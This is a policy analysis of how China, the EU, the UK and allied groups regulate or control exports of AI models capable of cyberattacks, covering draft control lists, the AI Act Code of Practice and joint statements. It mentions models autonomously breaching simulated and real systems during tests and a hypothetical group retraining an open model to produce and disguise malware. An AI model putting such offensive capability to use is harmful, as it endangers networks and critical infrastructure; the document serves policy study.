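| Computing clusters | Licence | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The ban on agents for sensitive uses may also cover some agents used in cyberattacks. An agent that a Chinese contractor builds for military hackers is mainly for defence use, so the ban could apply even if the agent writes no malicious code and instead breaks in with, for example, stolen passwords.

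A large model needs to meet only one of the three conditions. The compute figure is the same as in the US rule on model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed a month after China proposed its own version. The parameter count is easier to check than training compute, because anyone who holds the weights can count them. But it is a less reliable measure of ability, since a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

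The ranking condition applies to models in the top 10 on "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export. It could cover a model that reaches the frontier with little compute, which a compute threshold would miss. But like the benchmark average in the US rule's exemption for weaker closed models, it could miss a model that is exceptional only at hacking. A model can also drop out of the top 10 simply because stronger models appear.

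Token Runner lists the three figures for agents without "or", which suggests that an agent system has to meet all of them. If so, the entry would cover large teams of agents for industry much better than a hacking agent. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company in 32 steps, more than the 20 in the draft. But a single agent with a few dozen tools could attempt such an attack, and it would be far below the other two figures.

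The ministry has not named any model or company that the entries would cover. In *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), DIGITIMES expects the rules to define more clearly the restrictions on Chinese AI companies expanding overseas.

### API access, local deployment and open weights

The spokesperson said that whether a company is exporting technology depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves out of China. The treatment of large models mostly follows from that principle.

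Under the draft, a company that serves foreign customers with a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software subscription is not exporting large-model technology. The US Commerce Department took the opposite approach in June, when its order stopped foreign customers from using Claude Fable 5 over the internet.

Installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export. A German carmaker that wanted to run a top Chinese model on its own servers would have to wait for the developer to get a licence. The developer could receive an automatic licence if it put the model on its own cloud servers in Germany, because the ministry considers that arrangement less risky. The developer would still hold the weights and could cut off a customer.

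The spokesperson also exempted "lightweight" deployment on local devices, such as a compressed model in a phone or car. In that case a version of the weights does leave the developer's control, and a skilled user might be able to extract and modify it. The ministry presumably considers such models too weak to matter, but small models have been improving quickly.

Two provisions ease the rules for open-weight models. The list does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A new open-source release of listed AI technology still counts as an export, but it qualifies for an automatic licence. The spokesperson described this as "report and export", so developers would have to tell the ministry but should rarely have to wait.

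Together, these provisions make public release easier than a private sale. A developer who wants to give a restricted model's weights to one foreign company needs an ordinary licence. If the developer posts the weights online instead, the licence is automatic, and the list no longer covers the technology once it is published. The foreign company can then download the weights.

Automatic licences would also be available for joint research that uses foreign resources, for work on international standards, and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, would receive further help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

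### Does the API exemption reach the cyber entries?

The API exemption refers only to companies using "restricted large models" and places their services outside the controls on large-model technology. It does not mention the entries on malicious code or vulnerability discovery. A Chinese company that offered foreign customers an online service for finding software flaws could therefore be exempt from the large-model entry but still have to consider the vulnerability entry.

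The ministry's general principle probably puts such a service outside the controls too. If a customer in Brazil uploads a program and receives a list of its weaknesses, the technology that found them stays in China. The spokesperson also said that products made with the listed technologies are not controlled. The spokesperson probably meant mainly goods such as solar panels, but a vulnerability report is a product of the technology in much the same sense.

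Malicious code is a harder case. By the same reasoning, finished malware is a product, and the customer would receive it while the technology for generating it stays on the Chinese server. This would leave a large gap. The ministry justifies the ban by the danger of non-state actors, who need malware and have little use for the technology behind it. The Wassenaar list has a similar gap for intrusion software.

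Officials might not accept this reading, for two reasons. First, the exemption refers to restricted models, while the draft lists malicious-code generation as prohibited. Second, the ban on models trained on core data explicitly covers models that developers then offer as a service, so the drafters did not treat remote use as harmless in every case. A ministry that wanted to stop an online malware service could reasonably argue that the exemption was never meant for it, and Chinese criminal law might also apply. But the exemption's wording leaves the question open, and one sentence in the final catalogue could settle it.

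The automatic licence for open-source releases raises a similar problem. The spokesperson offered it for "AI technologies" generally, so it seems to include vulnerability discovery. If so, 360 could publish its flaw-finding system worldwide more easily than it could license it to one bank. The automatic licence probably cannot apply to malicious-code technology, because banned exports cannot be licensed.

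### Why China proposed the list

Observers have read the draft as a security measure, a way to keep valuable technology in China, and a move in the country's rivalry with the United States. The evidence for these motives differs from entry to entry, and no single motive explains the whole list.

Security is the best explanation for the ban on malicious-code technology. The ministry gave a detailed reason for the ban, and such technology has little commercial value for China to protect. The concern also seems fairly new. The cyber section of China's 2025 white paper on arms control, which came out before any model had completed a UK cyber range, reportedly did not mention AI. The ministries may simply have responded to models' new abilities, although an omission from a broad policy paper is weak evidence of what officials were thinking.

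The security explanation is less convincing for large models. RANE, a risk intelligence company, reports that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that anyone could download the model's successor, GLM-5.3, within a week of the announcement. A government that mainly feared foreign hackers using Chinese models would be unlikely to promise near-immediate approval for such releases.

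Commercial protection explains more of the list. Seventeen of the 40 entries are unrelated to AI, and many concern industries in which Chinese companies are strong, such as solar cells. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, but less sense if it is to prevent cyberattacks, because a hacking tool can still be dangerous after a better one appears. The registration duty also applies when a technology's owner comes under foreign control, which would help officials notice a foreign takeover of a Chinese start-up.

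Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said much the same in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), arguing that updating the catalogue could keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, instead told the state-run newspaper that the AI entries would prevent proliferation and protect international peace. The Russian security site SecurityLab put the commercial reading in the headline of Antipov (2026), *Великая китайская нейростена. Пекин прячет от мира свои лучшие наработки в кибербезе*, which translates roughly as "The great Chinese neural wall: Beijing hides its best cybersecurity work from the world".

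Reports of official meetings in the summer also support the commercial explanation. According to RANE, Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The officials were also considering making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak a company's model technology, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups. These ideas mostly concern Chinese technology passing out of Chinese control. The October draft is milder on open weights than those discussions suggested, perhaps because developers objected. The spokesperson said that the ministries had consulted major companies before publishing it.

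Yet the open-source provision doesn't fit this explanation well either, because publishing weights gives the technology to everyone. Chinese developers have gained users around the world by releasing open models, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation. The ministry may be more worried about private deals, in which one foreign buyer could obtain unpublished methods, a licence or an entire company.

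The evidence for a bargaining motive is mostly timing. Reuters reported the meetings a week after Washington lifted its order against Anthropic, and the October draft followed President Xi's visit to Washington, which China Briefing covered in late September. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposals as limiting tools that Beijing considers vital to competition with Washington as well as to national security. A draft is also useful in negotiations because a government can delay, narrow or drop it in return for concessions.

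But the ministry says the revision is routine and "not aimed at any particular country, region or entity", which is weak evidence because governments usually say this. The draft would also put only modest pressure on the United States, which is a better reason for doubt. American customers could still use Chinese models through APIs and downloads, and the firms most affected would be Chinese developers that want to license or install their best closed models abroad. The entries on solar technology might give Beijing more bargaining power than those on AI.

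A more mundane explanation, which fits the registration duty particularly well, is that the government wants to know what is being exported. The spokesperson said that one purpose of registration was to learn about demand for technology exports. Reuters, as quoted by Token Runner, wrote that the API exemption could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding while "giving Beijing greater oversight". Under automatic licensing, the ministry refuses almost nobody but learns who is releasing what. If officials later decide that open-weight models are too dangerous, they could turn this reporting system into a real licensing system.

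### Models A and B under the draft

Suppose Chinese companies had developed both models. Model A is above the compute threshold, so it would be a restricted large model. Its developer would not need a licence under the large-model entry to sell API access worldwide, but would need one to install A on a foreign customer's servers. It could probably get an automatic licence to run A on its own cloud abroad.

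Model B is below that threshold, but its seventh place on public leaderboards would make it a restricted model. This is the first rule so far to cover B because of its performance. The effect would be small, because B's developer could publish the weights under an automatic licence, and the list would not cover them once they were public. If B dropped to eleventh place before its release and had fewer than 2 trillion parameters, the developer would not need even that licence.

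Officials are more likely to apply the cyber entries to specialised systems than to general models such as A and B. Both models can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, so on a broad reading their weights contain technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, and perhaps for generating malicious code. But China would then be banning the export of capable general models that other parts of the draft allow with a licence. The ministry also says that companies will still be able to export the vast majority of AI technologies freely.

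Once the ban was in force, a group in China that trained B further to produce and disguise malware could not legally send the resulting model abroad, either by selling it privately or by publishing it. The Wassenaar entries would not have applied if the group published the files. But a group outside China could download B, do the same training there and share the result without exporting anything from China.

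## European Union law: cyber offence as a risk at home and as an export

The European Union named cyber offence as a danger of advanced AI models more than a year before China proposed its export list, but it did so in rules for models sold in Europe. The AI Act applies, for example, when a Californian company offers a model to customers in Paris. Exports, such as software that a Parisian company sends to a customer in Brazil, fall under the Dual-Use Regulation, which appears to have no entry for such models.

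Different officials administer the two laws. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the most capable models under the AI Act. The Commission's trade department is responsible for the Dual-Use Regulation, and national authorities issue the licences. Findings under one law do not count under the other. A European developer could report to the AI Office that its model is dangerous in a cyberattack and still not need a licence to send the model's weights abroad.

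### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add others because of their capabilities or number of users. CSET lists four extra duties for providers of these models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

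The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to carry out these duties. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is voluntary and the Code is not legally binding. A company that does not sign has the same four duties and must show compliance in another way.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, names four risks that signatories must examine for each model: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines cyber offence as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can do this by making attacks much easier for people who lack the skills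 or much more damaging, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically or writing exploits.

The Commission formally identified this risk early, publishing the chapter in July 2025, nine months before a model first completed one of the UK's cyber ranges. The definition does not require autonomy, so it also covers a model that guides a human attacker.

A signatory to the Code must define in advance the levels of cyber capability at which it would treat a model as more dangerous. It then tests the model, trying as hard as a serious attacker would to get harmful results, and normally has outside evaluators test it too. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. The chapter's safeguards include giving API access only to vetted customers at first and not publishing the weights straight away. Export licensing also relies on vetting customers, but the Code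 does not distinguish between customers inside and outside the EU.

The company must send the AI Office a report on all this before it releases the model, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether the break-ins during testing in 2026 triggered either deadline, because the duty applies to models on the EU market and some of the models involved had not been released.

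Signatories must also protect their models' weights from theft. The Code exempts a model from this commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The US rule on model weights contained a similar exemption.

The chapter applies to AI models, not to the AI systems that companies build with them. A firm that builds a hacking agent around another company's model therefore has no duties under the chapter, although the model's provider is supposed to consider what others could build with it. The Wassenaar entries can cover the agent but usually not the model. EU law contains both sets of rules, but only the Wassenaar entries apply to exports.

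### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

By August 2025, the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models were not on the list. These absences matter because British officials have linked the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap open models. The AI Act still applies to companies that have not signed but put their models on the EU market.

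The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to impose fines under these rules from 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also order a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

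A withdrawal order would be the EU's nearest equivalent to the US order of June 2026, which was meant to keep two models from foreigners. An EU order, however, would keep a model from Europeans and leave the developer free to sell it everywhere else.

The AI Act belongs on the second step of the five-step scale. It is binding, and the Code that implements it covers cyber offence, but the Act's duties depend on a model's size or general capability. They would not apply to a model that was exceptionally good at hacking but trained with little compute, unless the Commission designated it. An order withdrawing a particular model because of what it could do in a cyberattack would belong on the first step.

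### The Dual-Use Regulation and its catch-all clauses

Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, is the EU's main export control law. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and refused 487 transactions on security grounds.

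Annex I to the regulation is the common control list for all 27 EU countries. It reproduces the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software almost word for word, under codes such as 4A005 and 4D004. As under Wassenaar, then, an agent built for hacking may need a licence, but a general-purpose model probably doesn't.

The regulation's definition of an export includes making listed software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU, even if nobody there has downloaded it yet. If model weights were listed, this would cover private weights on a server from which a customer in Kenya could copy them. API access is much less clearly an export, because the customer can use the model but not obtain it.

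Four provisions can bring in items that are not on the common list:

| Provision | When an unlisted item needs a licence | Could it cover an AI model used for hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | It may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo | Rarely |
| Article 5 | It is a cyber-surveillance item that may be for repression or serious human rights violations | Only if someone designed it for covert surveillance |
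| Article 9 | A member state has decided to control it, for public security or human rights reasons | Yes, but only for exports from that state |
| Article 10 | Another member state has put it on a published national list, and the authorities have told the exporter about a worrying use | Yes, once one state has listed it |

Article 4 is less useful against military hackers than it looks, because the regulation defines military use mainly as building, testing or maintaining military equipment. A foreign cyber command that used a model to break into a ministry's network would not obviously be doing any of those things.

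Article 5 was the EU's response to sales of spyware to repressive governments. It applies to items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. It would cover an AI agent built for a foreign police force to break into dissidents' phones, but not an agent built to shut down power stations, because that agent is not designed for surveillance.

Both articles normally apply only when an authority has told the exporter of a problem or the exporter already knows of one. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 have done so under Article 4 and nine under Article 5, plus Belgium in part for both. Germany and France are in neither group, so the same suspicious sale could need a licence from Ireland but not from Germany.

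### National lists, and how one can bind another country's exporters

Under Article 9, a member state can control almost any dual-use item for reasons of public security without asking the other 26. According to the Official Journal, 19 countries have adopted such measures, though some have only given themselves the power to impose controls and have not yet listed any items.

Latvia has the entry closest to cyber offence. Its code 10D901, as described in the Official Journal, covers programs that a company makes for intelligence services specifically to secretly take, alter or destroy data on computers or networks. The inclusion of destruction means it covers sabotage as well as spying. A model that a company adapted for a foreign intelligence service would fit the description quite well, but a general-purpose model would not.

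Two other countries have powers that do not depend on a list. Finland can require a licence for an unlisted item if its intended use would significantly endanger public security or Finnish national security. Germany can restrict individual transactions, or order someone to act, to avert a danger to its essential security interests. The German power is the closest EU equivalent to the letter that Anthropic received in June. It may also have a firmer legal basis, since it applies to "transactions" and "actions" in general, so German officials who wanted to stop a company from selling API access might not have to prove that a model's reply is an export.

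Article 10 lets one EU country require export licences on the basis of another's national control list. Suppose the Netherlands listed the weights of AI models that can break into hardened networks, and the Commission published the Dutch list. If a developer in Munich planned to sell such weights to a buyer outside the EU, Germany could require a licence by telling the developer that the sale raised a public security concern. Germany would not need its own list. But the Dutch entry would not apply automatically across the EU, because the Munich developer would need no licence until the German authorities contacted it.

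The Commission published the latest compilation of national lists in July 2026. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, says the Dutch list mainly covers chipmaking equipment, the Finnish list mainly covers high-performance chips, and the more varied Spanish list includes quantum computers and surveillance systems. None of these descriptions mentions AI models. The entries printed in the Official Journal in May don't mention them either, but the Journal cites the French and Swedish lists without reproducing them.

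### What the 2025 and 2026 updates added

The Commission normally revises Annex I once a year to match what the international regimes have agreed. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the update in force since 15 November 2025 was the first to include items from outside the regimes. These items have their own "500-series" codes. In a code such as 3B501, the first digit after the letter shows where the control came from: 0 means Wassenaar, 5 means the EU added it, and 9 means it is a purely national entry, like Latvia's.

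The 2025 additions covered quantum technologies, chips, chipmaking equipment, and various advanced materials and manufacturing tools. The Commission adopted the next update on 14 September 2026. Like the 2025 update, it combined the regimes' decisions with the EU's own controls, as Bollhalder (2026) explains in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*. It took effect on 20 November, after a two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could object.

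*Check your material master*, a guide from the export control software company AEB, summarises the new entries. Most concern chips and chipmaking, such as equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Others cover ceramic materials and technology for gas turbine engines. The only addition that sounds close to hacking is "certain libraries" in the information security category, but that category deals mainly with encryption, and the description gives no reason to connect them with AI.

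According to summaries by the Commission and commentators, neither update adds model weights, AI agents or AI cyber tools. Both restrict hardware used to train and run models. EU export law is therefore similar to the published US rules as they have stood since November 2026, except that the EU never had an entry for weights to repeal.

### How free is the Commission to list AI models?

Article 17 of the regulation allows the Commission to amend Annex I only in line with commitments that the member states have accepted as members of the international regimes or under treaties. For years, the Commission therefore had to wait for a regime to agree before it could add an item it considered dangerous.

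Russia's veto at Wassenaar had already led some European governments to list blocked items on their own, but the Commission wanted the same public controls in all 27 countries, as it had argued in a January 2024 white paper. A common list also makes it harder to put pressure on one country at a time. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* gives the example of the Netherlands, which restricted sales of ASML's chipmaking machines to China under American pressure.

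The European Commission solved the problem by reading Article 17 generously. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) treats a promise by all the member states to control an item as a commitment they made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even though Wassenaar has not yet added the item to its list. The reasoning is a little strained, if only because Cyprus is an EU member and does not belong to Wassenaar. But it worked, and the controls were in force less than six months after the member states notified the Commission on 23 May 2025.

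The Commission could use the same method to add an entry for AI models. Russia could not veto the entry, and the method is not limited to hardware. The main obstacle is that all 27 governments would have to accept the commitment, including France, whose leading AI company, Mistral, publishes the weights of many of its models. Parliament or the Council could then still object.

The European Commission's power to amend the list was due to expire on 9 September 2026. In July, its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) called for a five-year extension, which happens automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it. The extension evidently went through, since the Commission adopted the new list five days after its power was due to expire.

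There is no public sign that the Commission or any member state has formally proposed an entry for AI models, but the public record is incomplete. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a register of EU documents, shows that papers on the 2026 list went to meetings of the Council's working group in January and April. The revised draft from April is restricted, so a government could have suggested adding AI models and been turned down without outsiders learning of it.

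Timing is a better explanation than secrecy. The 2026 update mostly carries out decisions from 2025, and the working group's second meeting took place in the same month a model first completed a UK cyber range. The EU has also tended to add items that its allies already control. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual-use list* (2025), the 2025 update brought the EU closer to the United States, which had already adopted many of the same controls. The EU no longer has an American entry on AI models to follow, since the US repeal took effect on the day the EU published its new list.

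Europe also has less to export. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so European governments have worried more about losing access to them than about exports of European models. dpa-AFX's *Nach US-Blockade* (2026) reported calls in July for the EU to respond better to American blocks on AI models, a problem that an EU export licence would not address.

The European Commission is evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation, including the article on cyber-surveillance, which could lead to a change. As part of this evaluation, the *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. Extending the article from surveillance to cyberattacks more generally would probably need new legislation, which takes far longer than adding an item to the control list.

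### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has had its own control list since it left the EU, although the EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland. As a Wassenaar member, Britain controls hacking tools in the same terms as the EU. Pillsbury reported in late 2025 that Britain would also adopt new controls on emerging technologies, but there is no public sign of an entry for AI models. Britain has done much more to measure AI cyber offence, through its AI Security Institute, than to control its export. Since 2022, a British rule broader than its EU counterpart has let officials require a licence for unlisted items intended for the armed forces, police or security services of embargoed countries and China. A model adapted for Chinese military hackers would fit that rule more easily than Article 4 of the EU regulation.

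### Models A and B under EU law

Both models are above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so both would count as having systemic risk if their developers offered them in the EU. This is the first rule so far that covers both A and B because of their training compute. Each developer would have to test for cyber offence and reduce the risk before release. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, but not from those on systemic risk, so B's developer could not avoid the systemic-risk duties by publishing the model's weights.

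The Commission's powers would be much more effective against A than against B. It could order A's developer to restrict API access in Europe, and the developer could comply the same day. If it ordered B's developer to withdraw B, people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

A group that trained B further for hacking would probably have no duties of its own as a model provider. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For B, that threshold is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, and training it to write better exploits could take a tiny fraction of that.

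Suppose instead that both developers were in the EU and wanted to serve customers abroad. A's developer could sell API access worldwide and could probably send A's weights to a foreign company, because Annex I has no entry for a general-purpose model. It would need a licence only if the authorities invoked a catch-all clause or a national measure. B's developer could publish the weights for anyone to download. As under the Wassenaar list, the group with the hacking version of B would need a licence to sell the files privately outside the EU, but not to post them publicly.

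## Joint action by allied governments

US allies depend mostly on American companies for the strongest AI models. They want to keep models that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously away from hostile states and criminals, but they also want to use the same models for their own defence. In 2026 allied governments issued several joint warnings about AI-assisted attacks, but none of their main joint texts restricts who may receive a model. The governments put more effort into getting access themselves.

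### The joint texts of 2026

The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, produced three of the main texts. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a declaration in Paris on 29 May. The leaders met at Evian in June and adopted nine statements, according to the G7 Research Group. One of these, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), has a paragraph on frontier AI. The digital ministers met again on 20 October, this time online, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the chair's statement from an official Japanese translation.

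Three other groups published something relevant. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* followed on 8 July. An international network of government AI institutes met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for evaluators, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

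| Text | Does it name AI cyberattacks? | Does it discuss spread between states? | What does it commit anyone to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 digital ministers, May | Yes, as misuse by "malicious actors" | No | Talks on comparing risk assessments |
| G7 leaders' growth statement, June | No, only "recent developments" in frontier models | Only "technology leakage" in general | Asks an expert group to share information |
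| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | Yes | No | Nothing |
| NATO leaders, July | No | No | Adopting AI models for their own forces |
| AI institutes in Seoul, per AISI | Only as test data to withhold | No | More guidance on testing |
| G7 chair, October, per 春夏冬 | Yes | Calls the risks global, without discussing which states might obtain the models | Nothing firm |

On the five-step scale, the May declaration, the Five Eyes warning and the October statement are formal flags, which are the third step. The leaders' growth statement and the institutes' work belong on the fourth step, and the Ankara declaration on the fifth.

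### The G7 texts

In a declaration in May, the G7 ministers treated misuse and the spread of models as separate subjects. They recognised that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and proposed a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. They also praised AI openness for "contributing to the broader diffusion of AI". They mentioned managing the possible risks of openness, but governments that welcome diffusion in these terms are unlikely to propose export licences for open weights.

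The G7's national cybersecurity agencies had been blunter two days earlier, in a statement that ANSSI (2026), the French agency, published after their plenary. They wrote that generative AI "is also being weaponized by cyber-threat actors", according to the text in Cybersecitalia (2026). They suggested regulation, policies or guidance where appropriate, and gave the example of a guide to listing the components of AI software. Such a list can help a buyer find a compromised part, but it does not control who obtains a model that can hack.

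The leaders at Evian asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices for frontier AI. The group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors, so the leaders seem to have been thinking mainly about banks. They also encouraged the cybersecurity agencies to talk to other G7 groups.

The same statement, issued five days after the US order against Anthropic's models, urges all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This is probably not a protest against the order, because the sentence appears in a passage about energy prices and the Strait of Hormuz.

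By October the ministers were discussing frontier models in more detail, including what developers could do at each stage and before release. The chair recorded a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The subject had become more urgent because several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests over the summer. But the ministers relied on voluntary cooperation with developers and existing bodies, including the Hiroshima AI Process. Under this G7 scheme, 31 organisations had publicly reported on their own practices by October.

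The ministers also considered a high-level group to link the G7's digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy work on frontier AI, but did not decide to create it. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so its creation may depend on whether the US government wants a standing forum where allies can question its decisions.

### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes agencies predicted that frontier models would transform "both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" within months. Six agency heads, two of them American, signed the warning. They addressed it to business leaders and recommended familiar precautions, such as patching faster, replacing unsupported systems and disconnecting machines that do not need to be online.

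The signatory agencies also advised companies to use AI for defence. They did not mention the US order, which on that day was still keeping Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, including the agencies' audiences in their own countries.

The agencies referred to "malicious actors" and "adversaries" without naming a country or discussing how an attacker might obtain a model. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) makes its own connection between the warning and fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could soon catch up.

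In September, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in warning that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. The agencies apparently acted without US allies, as the NSA's announcement names no allied agency. The allies may have disagreed, or the US government may have regarded the copying of American companies' models as a domestic matter.

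### NATO and the network of institutes

NATO leaders mentioned AI once in the Ankara declaration, saying they were "adopting powerful AI models", and mentioned cyber only as a military asset. The declaration did not address AI-enabled cyberattacks, though some allied officials were probably aware of the problem. A week before the summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape", according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

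Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who formerly led NATO's cyber policy, offered a better explanation in the same article. She said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and she expected them to talk on the sidelines instead. Her experience at NATO makes this prediction stronger evidence than outsiders have for a blocked AI proposal at Wassenaar, but it is not evidence that any ally vetoed a sentence about AI attacks.

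The network of AI institutes has a narrower role. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government.

The network had already tested AI agents together on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The guidance the network completed in Seoul covers general matters such as choosing benchmarks and getting the best performance out of a model. In a separate paper, the Canadian institute recommended that evaluators publish as much as possible but withhold cyber datasets, which could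 help attackers.

The network cannot restrict exports, but an export rule based on a model's capabilities would need this kind of work. If Canada and Japan agreed to control models that can break into well-defended computer networks, their testers would have to reach the same result for the same model. Otherwise, a developer could need a licence in one country but not the other.

### Which allies could use Mythos

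Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. The NSA and CISA tested the Mythos models for cyber defence and digital espionage, The Next Web reports, and in one government test Mythos found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. At first only a few allied countries could evaluate the model, including Britain through its AI Security Institute.

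The EU had to negotiate for longer. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, according to The Next Web. At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to receive it. In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it later admitted about 50 more. NATO is also a member of Glasswing.

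The US order of 12 June interrupted this expansion. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, so foreign partners that already had the older model presumably kept it. ENISA was still negotiating the terms of its access at the time. After the US government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

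By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes only. It did not have the newer version, 5.1, which Anthropic had by then. An insider told reporters that Britain's institute did not have it either. An agency that tests an older model may underestimate what an attacker with a newer one could do.

Allied agencies therefore needed Anthropic's approval, and after the June order they also had reason to worry about getting the US government's. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published its criteria for foreign partners, so an agency that waits for months cannot tell whether the reason is a failed security check, a failed commercial negotiation or a diplomatic dispute.

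### Reactions to the June order

Allied politicians mostly treated the order as a warning about dependence on American suppliers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days later that "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). He thought the mistake would be to accept the dependence and fail to diversify.

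The British government does not appear to have made a formal statement. The closest thing to an official response came from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who called the central issue for national security and defence "a question of our AI capability", according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Al Carns, a Member of Parliament, complained that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building its own competitive models.

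European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised the matter with G7 leaders and technology executives at Evian. She argued that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). In July the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out its policy on frontier AI and security. The Commission and ENISA are now planning controlled access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of the year.

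There is no clear sign that the Japanese government responded publicly to the order itself. At the October meeting, Japan's communications minister offered to cooperate with G7 partners on risk assessment and information sharing, and is not reported to have criticized the US government.

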